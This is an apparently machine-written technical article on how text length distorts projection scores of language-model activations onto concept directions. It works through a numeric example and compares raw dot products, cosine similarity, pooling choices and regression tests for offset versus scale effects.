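# Normalizing projection scores: cosine similarity, RMSNorm, per-position centering, whitening and length-matched baselines

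## What a projection score measures and how text length enters it

A projection score measures how strongly a language model's internal state, at some point in a text, points along a direction that represents a concept. The concept can be truthfulness, toxicity, refusal or anything else for which someone can collect contrasting examples. Researchers use these scores to monitor models, compare texts, and decide how strongly to steer a model by editing its internal state. Computing the score takes only one dot product per token, but the score can be misleading because it can rise when a text gets longer or the vectors inside the model get larger, even if the concept is no more present. Possible corrections include dividing by the size of the vector, subtracting an average for each position, and comparing with a neutral text of the same length. A correction that works for one kind of length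 effect may not remove another, so it helps to know first how length affects the score.

### From a text to a number

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of several hundred to many thousand numbers, called its embedding. Each layer in turn computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector. The running total is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The value of the residual stream at one token, after one layer, is an activation, written h.

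In principle, no single coordinate of h has to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So people look for a direction in the space instead of a coordinate.

The usual way to find one is the difference of means. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, take 256 pairs of positive and negative examples of a concept, record the activation at the last prompt token of each, and average the two sets separately. With μ₊ and μ₋ for the two averages, the concept direction is

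v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

where the double bars stand for the norm, the ordinary Euclidean length of a vector. Dividing by it makes v a unit vector. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses the same subtraction without the division, and sorts the examples by the model's own predicted labels instead of the correct ones.

Subtraction removes what the two sets have in common and keeps their differences, which ideally include the concept but also include anything else that happens to differ between the sets. If the positive prompts are a few tokens longer, their last tokens sit at later positions, and anything in the activation that depends on position ends up in v.

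Given a direction, the raw projection of a new activation is the dot product h · v.

### Norm times cosine

For any two vectors, the dot product equals the product of their norms and the cosine of the angle between them. Since v has norm 1,

h · v = ‖h‖ × cos θ

with θ the angle between h and v. The raw projection therefore mixes two quantities. The cosine measures how well the activation lines up with the concept direction. The norm measures how large the activation is, whatever it points at. An activation with norm 10 and cosine 0.3 gets a score of 3, and so does one with norm 30 and cosine 0.1, though the former lines up with the concept three times as well.

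The distinction matters more for language models than for vectors in general. Most current models are "pre-norm", meaning that each layer rescales a copy of the residual stream to a standard size before computing anything from it (RMSNorm is the most common way to do this). *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) explains that the model's forward computation then depends far more on the direction of h than on its scale, and that a coordinate can grow very large without much changing what the next layer computes. The raw projection is measured before that rescaling, so it contains the norm as a factor, which the next layer mostly discards.

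### Offset and scale

Suppose that lengthening a text, with the concept content held fixed, turns the activation h into ah + b, where a is a positive number and b a fixed vector. The score becomes

a(h · v) + b · v

If a = 1, length acts as an offset that shifts every text's score by the same amount, b · v. The concept gap, the difference in average score between texts that carry the concept and neutral texts, does not change. If b = 0, length acts as a scale effect that multiplies both the scores and the gap by a. Real activations can show both effects at once.

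For example, let activations have three coordinates: one for the concept, one for position in the text, and one for everything else. The direction should be (1, 0, 0), but suppose the positive examples averaged 4 units higher than the negative ones on the concept coordinate and also 3 units higher on the position coordinate. The difference of means is then (4, 3, 0), and dividing by its norm of 5 gives v = (0.8, 0.6, 0), which is contaminated by position. The example uses two short texts and two versions of what happens when they get longer.

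| Text | Activation | Norm | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short neutral | (1, 1, 10) | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Short concept | (3, 1, 10) | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| Long neutral, case A (offset) | (1, 5, 20) | 20.6 | 3.8 |
| Long concept, case A (offset) | (3, 5, 20) | 20.8 | 5.4 |
| Long neutral, case B (scale) | (2, 2, 20) | 20.2 | 2.8 |
| Long concept, case B (scale) | (6, 2, 20) | 21.0 | 6.0 |

In case A, length adds the vector (0, 4, 10) to both activations. Only the position part of this vector lies along v, and it adds 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to each score. The concept gap is therefore 1.6 for both short and long texts, but the long neutral text, at 3.8, scores higher than the short concept text, at 3.0. In case B, every coordinate doubles, so the scores double and the gap grows from 1.6 to 3.2. The long neutral text, at 2.8, scores just below the short concept text, at 3.0, but it still exceeds a threshold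 set on short texts at 2.2, halfway between their scores of 1.4 and 3.0.

The AUROC is a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen concept text scores above a randomly chosen neutral one. Pooling short and long texts gives an AUROC of 0.75 in case A, because one of the four possible pairs is in the wrong order, and 1.0 in case B, even though the length effect there doubles every score.

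With the clean direction (1, 0, 0), the offset in case A would have had no effect, and the scores would be 1 and 3 for both short and long texts. In case B, the long-text scores would still double, to 2 and 6. An offset changes the score only if the direction overlaps with it, while a scale effect changes any nonzero score. The norms roughly double with text length in both cases, so their rise doesn't show whether the norm is driving the score, as it is in case B but not in case A.

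Length distorts the comparison most when it is correlated with the concept in the data. In case A, the apparent gap between long concept texts and short neutral ones is 5.4 − 1.4 = 4.0, of which 2.4 is due to length. The gap between short concept texts and long neutral ones is −0.8, which would make the direction appear to point the wrong way.

Other features of a prompt can also confound projection scores in real models. *Representation Without Control* (2026) built a direction for whether a gambler's gain or loss was final or existed only on paper, and compared projections on it with the wagers a model chose. A projection one standard deviation higher went with a wager 84.44 Swiss francs larger, a highly significant association. After controls for each prompt's role in its pair, domain, kind of outcome, amount and source, the figure fell to 5.21 francs (p = 0.776). Length was not one of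 the controls, so the result is not evidence about length effects in particular. It does show that differences in the make-up of prompts can account for almost all of a raw association that seemed to be about the concept.

### How much norms vary along a text

Case B requires norms that change as a text gets longer. Whether they do depends on which tokens are measured. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the norm's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean) in seven models on ten collections of text, from news to computer code. They took the measurements at a layer three quarters of the way through each model.

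| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |

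At the last prompt token, where most concept directions come from, Llama and Qwen norms barely vary. A doubling like the one in case B would be more than twelve standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but about two in Gemma-2-9B. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect this is because Gemma places its normalization steps differently. The variation also depends on the kind of text, and in Gemma it ranges from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers.

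In most of the instruction-tuned models tested (those trained further to follow instructions), the norms of generated tokens are nearly constant from one position to the next. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has only learned to continue text, is the big exception. A length effect that works through the norm should therefore be measured in the model being studied rather than assumed. For a typical chat model's responses, a small effect is probably the right default expectation.

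Even a small change in the norm can matter, because the norm multiplies the whole score, including any part that concept and neutral texts share. If neutral texts score 10 and concept texts score 10.5, an 8% change in the norm moves a score by about 0.8, which is more than the 0.5 gap between the two groups.

Some researchers go further and treat norm variation as minor in general. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found tightly concentrated norms in seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with a coefficient of variation that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the vector's dimension. The tight concentration agrees with the Llama and Qwen figures for last prompt tokens, but the coefficient does not shrink across the three instruction-tuned Llama models, where it rises slightly with model size, from 6.0% to 8.8%.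 The Gemma figures do not look concentrated at all. The paper's diagnostics are averages over layers for 40 prompts per model, a narrower base than ten corpora. The paper also argues that normalization steps constrain the norm of the residual stream. This is doubtful for pre-norm models, where those steps change only the copy a layer takes as input, not the stream itself.

There is even some reason to expect a component of the norm to shrink along a text. Attention, the mechanism by which a token takes in information from earlier tokens, outputs a weighted average of vectors, and averages of vectors that point in different directions are short. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, model the averaged vectors as having norm 1 and a cosine α with a common axis. With attention weights pᵢ that sum to one, the expected squared norm of the output is

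α² + (1 − α²) × E[Σ pᵢ²]

The first token can attend only to itself, so its one weight is 1 and the output has norm 1. If a later token spreads its attention evenly over n tokens, the sum of squared weights is 1/n. For α = 0.5, the output norm then falls to about 0.51 by the 64th token. Real attention is less even, but in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B the measured norm still falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at position 64. These norms are for the output of one attention step and don't directly show how the total in the residual stream changes, but they are evidence against assuming that more text always produces larger vectors.

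### The first token and the choice of tokens

The huge figures for all prompt tokens come largely from the start of the prompt. In many models, the first token's activation is an outlier, many times larger than the rest. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) reports a first-token norm of about 593 in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B and 265 in Mistral-7B, both around 14 times the typical norm at the same layer. If one token in a hundred has 14 times the norm of the others, and the others are all equal, the coefficient of variation is 114%.

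Peng and colleagues trace the outlier to the first two layers or so. Because the first token attends only to itself, its attention output isn't mixed with information from other tokens, and the feed-forward parts of the layers amplify that output into a large vector with a nearly fixed direction. Normalization also seems to play a part. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the first token's norm in GPT-2 Medium jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, but stays between roughly 300 and 500 in a version of the model without LayerNorm, an older relative of RMSNorm.

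The size of the outlier depends heavily on the model. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, recorded the largest ratio at any layer for each of sixteen models. It was 310 in Llama-3.1-8B, 203 in Mistral-7B, between 10 and 42 in the Pythia family, 3.4 to 5.7 in Qwen3.5, and 1.5 in the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo-2. The Llama and Mistral peaks came at layer 2, before ordinary tokens have grown much, which may be why they are so far above the factor of 14 that Ruscio and colleagues give. McClendon and colleagues note that the outlier can also occur at delimiters such as punctuation, not just at the first position.

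The outlier affects a projection score when the score is averaged over all the tokens of a text. Llama and Mistral models put the same start marker in front of every input, and since the marker attends only to itself, its activation is always identical. Ruscio and colleagues found exactly zero variation across eight prompts. The marker's contribution to the average score is therefore a constant divided by the number of tokens. If its activation has a norm of 593 and a cosine of 0.05 with the concept direction, it adds 3.0 to the average score of a ten-token text and 0.3 to that of a hundred-token text. Without any change in the tokens' activations, the longer text gets the lower score, or the higher one if the cosine is negative.

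Gahtan and colleagues found this kind of distortion in a different statistic, which measures how much successive layers repeat one another. When they computed it from plain averages over tokens, Gemma-3-12B was the only one of the sixteen models on the wrong side of a theoretical reference value, by 17%. When they scaled each token's vector to norm 1 before averaging, Gemma-3-12B was on the same side as the other fifteen, 34% from the reference value.

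Other ways of reducing a text to one score can themselves make the score depend on length. A sum over tokens grows with the number of tokens if the average score is positive. A maximum grows because more tokens mean more chances of a high value. For independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected maximum is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean with ten tokens and 2.5 with a hundred. Reading only the last token avoids these effects, but the position of that token depends on the length of the text.

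### Growth across layers

Norms also grow from layer to layer, which is easily confused with growth along a text. Measurements in 2023 on GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, put the growth at about 4.5% a layer, which compounds to nearly a factor of five between layers 5 and 41. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports 7.7% a layer for Gemma-2-2B, 11.1% for GPT-2 small and 32.6% for Qwen3-8B-Base. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) attributes the growth to the pre-norm design, in which every block adds its update to the stream and nothing scales the stream back down. This growth is only a tendency, and in Llama-3.2-3B the first-token norm drops from 595 at layer 20 to 248 at layer 27, the last.

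The growth of norms with depth does not affect a comparison between a short and a long text at the same layer of the same model, but it means raw scores can't be compared between layers. They can't be compared between models either, because norms differ in scale from model to model. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports norms in GPT-J and Pythia 4.8 to 20.1 times as large as in Llama at each of the five layers studied.

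### Position as an offset

Case A instead requires activations that contain information about position and a concept direction that overlaps with that information. Older models added a position vector to every token. Most current models use rotary embeddings, which are applied only inside the attention computation and are designed to encode only the distance between two tokens. This design may not rule out an offset from absolute position.

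Ruscio and colleagues measured how much of the variation in attention scores absolute position explains once the distance between tokens is accounted for. Part of the effect comes from the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. They removed the mask to isolate the part that comes from the residual stream, and 35% of the effect remained in Llama-3.2-3B, 12% in Mistral-7B and 9% in Qwen-2.5-3B. This split assumes that the two parts add up, which they regard as approximate.

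The surviving part is strongest at the start of a text. In Llama-3.2-3B, absolute position explains an extra 11% of the variance for the first five tokens, 1% for tokens 50 to 99, and 0.1% beyond token 200. If concept directions pick up position in the same way, the offset would be a bigger problem when comparing texts of 5 and 50 tokens than texts of 200 and 250. This is an extrapolation, because the measurements concern attention scores, not projections onto a concept direction. The running example also simplifies by using a single position coordinate. When Ruscio and colleagues removed the one direction that best predicts position in Llama-3.2-1B, the total effect fell by only 3%, so position information appears to be spread over many directions, any of which a difference of means can pick up.

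## Finding out how length affects the score

Published measurements can't be used to determine whether length acts on a particular score as an offset or as a scale effect, because norms and position information differ too much between models. Finding out requires a set of concept texts and a set of neutral texts, both with a good spread of lengths, and a few checks done in order. The first check is on pooling, the step that turns many token scores into one score for the text, because a pooling fault can look like the effects the later checks are meant to find.

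### Check the pooling first

As noted above, a first-token outlier shifts the mean of a short text more than that of a long one. Suppose the outlier has a projection of 14 and every other token of a neutral text has a projection of 1.4. The mean over n tokens is then 1.4 + 12.6/n, which gives a score of 2.66 for a 10-token text and 1.53 for a 100-token text. Excluding the outlier makes the mean 1.4 at every length, so if scores still change with length after it is excluded, the change has another cause.

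The token to leave out is not always the first. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found extreme values in Llama-2-7B at both the starting token and the first period or newline, so a short text without a period may have one outlier where a longer text has two. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B has its outlier at the start marker if the input has one, and at the first period otherwise, so changing the tokenizer settings can change which token to drop. McClendon and colleagues found that the position also varied with the random seed used in training, and they located the outlier by its size instead of assuming position zero. Their method is safer, but it requires checking each model's norms, because a cutoff at ten times the median norm would miss the relatively small outliers in Qwen3.5. Aparin and Gaintseva found that generated tokens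 have nearly constant norms in most instruction-tuned models, so scoring only those tokens usually avoids the problem.

Dropping an outlier doesn't fix other problems with pooling. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) score a sentence by the highest cosine among its tokens. Taking the cosine removes the norm, but the maximum still tends to rise with sentence length. If the sentences that express a concept are longer than the neutral ones, part of the difference in their scores comes from length.

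A mean has the opposite weakness. Five tokens that each score 10 above the rest raise the mean of a 10-token text by 5, but that of a 100-token text by only 0.5. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. One remedy was to use the highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average, so that the rest of a long prompt would not dilute a harmful passage. In a plot, dilution appears as a concept gap that shrinks with length.

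A second pooling rule is worth trying, especially on short texts. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) compared pooling rules by task performance and found that results were most sensitive at short lengths and stable by 64 or 128 tokens.

### Plot the score, the norm and the cosine

The next step is to plot each text's raw projection, norm and cosine against its token count, with concept texts and neutral texts in separate panels. A logarithmic length axis helps because position information is strongest in the first few tokens.

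If the activation norm doesn't change with length, a scale effect can't explain a trend in the score, because a scale effect multiplies the whole activation and would therefore change the norm. A flat norm may be common in chat models, since turn-by-turn measurements in dialogue models showed no trend in the norm. A rising norm is much less conclusive, as the running example showed.

The panels have to be separate because a trend across all texts can come from differences between groups. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, gives a striking example. The method under study scores attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, for social bias. It projects a head's output onto a reference direction, squares the positive values and averages them over the response. Across responses to four kinds of prompt, this score had a correlation of −0.758 with response length.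 Within each kind of prompt the picture was different. (The 95% intervals here come from the standard approximation for a correlation with that many texts.)

| Prompt asks for | Texts | Correlation with length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct answer | 60 | −0.679 | −0.80 to −0.51 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40 | +0.224 | −0.09 to +0.50 |
| A detailed explanation | 60 | −0.277 | −0.50 to −0.02 |
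| One short sentence | 60 | −0.025 | −0.28 to +0.23 |

The kind of prompt alone explained 64% of the variance in the score, against 43% for length alone. The average scores didn't follow length either: after adjustment, the prompts with the shortest and the longest responses both had high scores, and the detailed explanations in between had low ones. Alam had predicted a length effect, and several correlational checks had supported it before this experiment led him to reject it. His rejection is convincing for the pooled correlation but less so for length in general, because the short-sentence responses averaged only 10 tokens and provide little evidence about differences of hundreds of tokens.

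### Test for scale or offset

In the model of length from the previous section, a long text's score is a times the short text's score plus b · v. Take the difference between concept and neutral averages and the offset cancels, which leaves

long gap = a × short gap

The ratio of the two gaps estimates the scale factor a. The offset is then the long neutral average minus a times the short neutral average.

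| | Short gap | Long gap | Scale factor a | Offset b · v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 | 3.8 − 1 × 1.4 = 2.4 |
| Case B | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2 | 2.8 − 2 × 1.4 = 0 |

A constant gap indicates an offset, while a growing gap indicates a change in scale. When an offset and a change in scale are both present, the same two steps separate them, as long as the concept content is the same at both lengths.

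With many different lengths, a regression does the same job:

score = β₀ + β₁C + β₂x + β₃Cx

Here C is 1 for concept texts and 0 for neutral ones, and x is the token count or its logarithm. The gap at length x is β₁ + β₃x. If β₃ is zero, length adds the same amount, β₂x, to the scores of both groups. With x set to 0 for short texts and 1 for long ones, case A has β₂ = 2.4 and β₃ = 0, and case B has β₂ = 1.4 and β₃ = 1.6. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes Johnson and Neyman's 1936 technique for testing the gap at each value of x. Here it would find the lengths at which the score no longer reliably separates the groups.

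The gap may also grow because longer concept texts contain more of the concept. The neutral texts help to distinguish this from a scale effect, which multiplies neutral scores too, as in case B. If neutral scores average close to zero, doubling them barely changes the average but doubles the standard deviation.

For generated responses, the plots are worth repeating with the number of tokens still to come on the length axis. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that models encode their remaining output length linearly, so a direction in activation space tracks it. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B along that direction at layer 24 changed the average length of its answers to math problems from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283. If a concept direction overlaps with this one, its scores would include an offset that depends on how much the model is about to write, and this offset could differ between two tokens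 at the same position. Nobody seems to have measured how often concept directions overlap with it.

### Split the change into norm and cosine

Since the raw projection is a norm times a cosine, it is tempting to ask how much of a change came from each. Write r for the norm and c for the cosine, with subscripts 1 and 2 for the short and the long text. Then

r₂c₂ − r₁c₁ = (r₂ − r₁) × (c₁ + c₂)/2 + (c₂ − c₁) × (r₁ + r₂)/2

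Multiplying out the right-hand side gives the left-hand side exactly. In words, the change in score is the change in norm times the mean cosine, plus the change in cosine times the mean norm. For the neutral texts of case A, the norm goes from 10.10 to 20.64 and the cosine from 0.139 to 0.184, which gives

10.54 × 0.161 + 0.0455 × 15.37 = 1.70 + 0.70 = 2.40

In case A, length doesn't multiply anything, and the whole 2.40 rise in the score comes from the 4 units added on the position coordinate. The 10 units added on the third coordinate make the activation much larger without changing the score, yet the split attributes 71% of the rise to this increase in the norm.

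Two more calculations show how little the percentages mean. For the concept texts of case A, the same added vector gives a split of 2.82 − 0.42 = 2.40, so the norm's share is 118%. With the clean direction (1, 0, 0), the neutral score doesn't change, yet the split is 0.78 − 0.78 = 0. In case B the split correctly attributes the entire change to the norm, but we can't tell from the split alone whether an attribution is correct.

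In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Frank (2026) traces splits of this kind through economics, demography and evolutionary biology, and derives them all from the rule for a change in a product. He writes that, without further assumptions, the result is "purely a description of change with no explicit causal meaning."

Even as a description, the split between norm and cosine depends on which text's cosine is the reference. The norm's part is 1.46 (61% of the change) with the short text's cosine and 1.94 (81%) with the long text's. The formula above averages the two versions, which can even have opposite signs. If the norm doubles from 10 to 20 while the cosine goes from −0.1 to 0.1, the norm's part is −1 in one version and +1 in the other, so the average is zero even though the norm doubled. This can easily happen because cosines with a concept direction are often close to zero.

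In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in a related method that divides the difference between two groups into parts. They compared the deaths of men and women in 139 subsets of intensive-care data. With linear regression, switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets, though the reversal was significant at the 5% level in only two. They recommend always reporting the results for both reference groups, and this advice also applies to projection scores.

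The identity is exact for two single activations, but group averages add a covariance term. A group's mean score is its mean norm times its mean cosine, plus the covariance of norm and cosine, so a change in that covariance also changes the mean score. The same is true of averages over the tokens of a text.

### When longer texts carry more of the concept

A longer apology may simply be more apologetic. In that case the higher score is correct, and removing the length effect removes signal.

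Plots of scores cannot rule this out. The long neutral text in case A has the activation (1, 5, 20). An activation of (4, 1, 20.2) would have the same score (3.8), norm (20.6) and cosine (0.18), but compared with the short text it has gained 3 units of the concept and nothing on the position coordinate. An activation of (6, 1, 19.9) matches the long concept text in the same way. With these two activations instead, all the plots, the gap test and the split would give the same results.

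The missing information has to come from outside the scores, either from people who rate how much of the concept each text contains or from texts built to contain a known amount. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) built paragraphs of 5 or 10 sentences from financial reports and varied how many of the sentences concerned a concept such as the environment. In the 10-sentence paragraphs, the rank correlation between the number of sentences about the concept and the score was 0.82 to 0.93 for a probe averaged over tokens, and 0.41 to 0.83 for cosine scores with a set of concept directions.

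Those correlations hold the number of sentences fixed, so they show that the scores vary with the concept but not whether they also vary with length. The same construction can test length by comparing paragraphs with 2 concept sentences out of 5 to paragraphs with 4 out of 10. A mean over tokens should give both about the same score, because the share of concept sentences is equal, while a sum should be about twice as large for the longer paragraphs. Matched prompts, covered in their own section below, apply the same idea to neutral texts.

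Adjusting for length in a regression is a weaker substitute for comparing texts of equal length. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) tested whether removing an empathy-related direction from a Gemma model made its replies less empathetic. The removal also made the replies about 34 words shorter. A classifier's empathy score fell by 0.292 after adjustment for length, and by 0.193 after adjustment for both length and prompt. A comparison within each prompt gave a drop of 0.22 that was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Almost every reply had become shorter, so there were few replies of equal length to compare, and the adjustment had to extrapolate. Because the intervention itself changed the length, adjusting for length could also have removed part of the real effect. The same problem arises whenever a concept itself makes texts longer.

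### How many texts the slopes need

The test for scale or offset needs far more texts than the test for a length effect, because it compares two differences. Suppose there are m texts in each of four cells (short and long, concept and neutral), and scores within a cell have standard deviation σ. The standard error of the neutral shift is σ√(2/m), and that of the change in the gap is 2σ/√m. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ at the 5% level, the change in the gap requires about

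m = 31 × (σ/δ)²

texts per cell. If σ is 1.6, the same as the short gap, then 7 texts per cell are enough to detect the neutral shift of 2.4 in case A. Detecting the doubled gap in case B takes 32. A gap that grows by only a quarter takes about 500.

A nonsignificant β₃ is therefore poor evidence for an offset. With 32 texts per cell, the 95% interval for the change in the gap extends about 1.1 on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would be compatible with a gap that shrinks or grows by two thirds. Calling the gap constant requires deciding beforehand how much change would matter and collecting enough texts for the whole interval to fall within that limit. A wider spread of lengths also narrows the interval, since the standard error of a slope is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of x. Both groups need to cover the same range of lengths, or the regression will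 extrapolate.

The confidence interval for the slope should treat each text as one observation, because tokens from the same text are not independent. In *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026), a study of attention patterns, treating about 7,200 measurements from at most 50 texts as independent would have given a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, but resampling whole texts gave margins of up to 4 points. For projection scores, a similar bootstrap draws whole texts with replacement, repeats the pooling and the regression on each draw, and takes the middle 95% of the slopes as the interval. If several texts answer the same prompt, the bootstrap should draw prompts instead. The interval for the scale factor a should be computed the same way, and it will be wide if the short gap is small, because that gap is the denominator of a.

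## Cosine similarity instead of the raw dot product

The simplest correction is to divide the raw projection by the norm of the activation, which leaves only the cosine:

cosine score = (h · v) / ‖h‖ = cos θ

Any positive factor that multiplies the whole activation appears in both the numerator and the denominator of cosine similarity, so it cancels. This happens separately for each activation, so nobody has to estimate the factor or know what caused it.

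Cosine similarity doesn't remove an additive offset. If sequence length adds a vector b to the activation h, the score becomes (h · v + b · v) / ‖h + b‖, so b affects both the numerator and the denominator. Dividing by the norm also doesn't change the direction v, so any position information in v remains. A few coordinates with very large values can still dominate the norm, which whitening addresses.

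### The running example after division

| Text | Raw score | Norm | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short neutral | 1.4 | 10.1 | 0.139 |
| Short concept | 3.0 | 10.5 | 0.286 |
| Long neutral, case A (offset) | 3.8 | 20.6 | 0.184 |
| Long concept, case A (offset) | 5.4 | 20.8 | 0.259 |
| Long neutral, case B (scale) | 2.8 | 20.2 | 0.139 |
| Long concept, case B (scale) | 6.0 | 21.0 | 0.286 |

Cosine similarity fixes case B completely. Long texts get the same scores as short ones, so a threshold set on short texts works for both.

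In case A, cosine similarity scores both concept texts above both neutral texts, which raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 1.0. But the cosine gap between concept and neutral texts falls from 0.147 at one length to 0.075 at the other. Concept and neutral texts of the same length have almost the same norm, so the cosine gap is roughly the raw gap divided by that norm. The raw gap stays at 1.6 while the norm doubles.

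Cosine similarity repairs the order partly by luck. As length adds more of the vector (0, 4, 10), both cosines move toward that vector's cosine with v, 0.223, with the neutral score approaching from below and the concept score from above. The 10 unrelated units shrink the gap between the scores, but they also keep the long neutral text from scoring too high. If length added only the position part, (0, 4, 0), the long neutral text would have a cosine of 0.339, well above that of the short concept text.

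### Dilution

With the clean direction (1, 0, 0), the raw scores in case A are 1 and 3 at both lengths, so they have no length effect to correct. Cosine similarity introduces one, lowering the scores from 0.099 and 0.286 for the short texts to 0.048 and 0.144 for the long ones. If length added the same vector a second time, the concept text's score would fall to 0.095, below the short neutral text's 0.099.

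The reason is that the cosine measures the concept component relative to everything else in the activation. Write t for the raw projection divided by the norm of the part of h at right angles to v. Then

cos θ = t / √(1 + t²)

When t is small, as is typical for concept directions, the cosine similarity is almost equal to t. Enlarging the rest of the activation moves the score closer to zero, even if the concept component stays the same.

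Dilution is an error if the score is meant to measure how much of the concept a text contains, because the score falls from 0.286 to 0.144 while the concept coordinate stays fixed at 3. But the fall may be real if the score is meant to measure how strongly the next layer receives the concept. A pre-norm layer rescales the activation before processing it, so a component that makes up half as much of the total arrives at about half the strength, apart from the effect of the learned gains, which the next section covers.

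Dilution does little harm among texts of the same length. If their norms are all about equal, dividing by them shrinks the gap and the noise by about the same factor, so the ranking hardly changes. Dilution matters when texts of different lengths are scored against the same threshold, or when the unrelated part of the activation varies a lot from text to text.

### Sensitivity to a constant offset

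Adding the same offset to every activation doesn't change the ranking of raw scores or the gaps between them, but it can change the ranking of cosine scores. For example, a neutral text with the activation (1, 1, 3) has a lower raw score than the short concept text, 1.4 against 3.0, but a higher cosine, 0.42 against 0.286, because its norm is so small. Adding (0, 0, 20) to both activations doesn't change the raw scores, since this vector is perpendicular to v. But it reverses the order of the cosines, which become 0.061 for the neutral text and 0.099 for the concept text.

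A cosine ranking depends on where the origin lies, and there is no special reason to treat the origin of activation space as neutral. Real activations tend to share a large common component. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between 500 random pairs of activations from dialogues. The averages were 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.62 in Qwen3-8B and 0.21 in Mistral-7B-Instruct, whereas the average for unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be close to zero.

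For a large set of unit vectors, the average pairwise cosine is about the squared norm of their mean. In Qwen3-8B, the shared component therefore accounts for about 62% of the squared norm. If this component is orthogonal to v, its only effect is to shrink every cosine score by a factor of about 1.6. Subtracting a mean before taking the cosine removes the shared component.

Cosines are also not fully comparable across models, even though their range is fixed. Shafran and colleagues chose the cosine over the projection to put different methods on a comparable scale, and it does remove differences in norm. But the cosine between a fixed vector and a random direction in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.031 for a model with 1,024 dimensions and 0.016 for one with 4,096. A cosine of 0.05 is therefore less remarkable in the smaller model.

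### Averaging over tokens before or after dividing

A text has many tokens, so someone has to decide whether to compute a cosine for each token and average the results, or to average the activations and compute one cosine. These give different numbers:

cosine of the average = (token cosines averaged with the norms as weights) × (mean token norm / norm of the average activation)

The first factor gives a token with 14 times the usual norm 14 times the usual weight. The second factor is at least 1 and grows when the tokens point in different directions, because their average then has a small norm.

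Suppose the first token has a norm of 140 and is at right angles both to v and to the other tokens, all of which have the activation of the short neutral text. Without this outlier, the average of the token cosines and the cosine of the average activation are both 0.139 at any length. With it, the average of the cosines is 0.125 for a 10-token text and 0.137 for a 100-token text, while the cosine of the average is 0.075 for the 10-token text and 0.137 for the 100-token text. The outlier has the same weight as any other token in the average of the cosines, but it dominates the average activation of a short text.

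The second factor depends on length even without an outlier. If all tokens have norm 1 and an average pairwise cosine of 0.2, their mean has a norm of 0.53 with 10 tokens and 0.46 with 100. If the tokens in both texts have the same average cosine with v, the mean's cosine with v is 16% higher for the longer text.

Averaging the token cosines is better for comparing texts of different lengths. It is the same as scaling each activation to norm 1, averaging, and taking the raw projection of the result. However, a token with an unusually small norm counts as much as any other, and its cosine can be noisy. Like any mean over tokens, this average also understates a concept that appears in only a few tokens of a long text.

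### Whether the norm predicts the concept

Dividing by the norm discards each activation's magnitude, so cosine similarity loses signal if magnitude helps distinguish concept texts from neutral ones.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested this with three linear probes: one on raw activations, one on the same activations scaled to norm 1, and one that saw only the norm. They used the seven models whose norms were tabulated earlier and four datasets, on truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (CivilComments) and sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB). Averaged over the models, the accuracies were:

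| Dataset | Raw activation | Scaled to norm 1 | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
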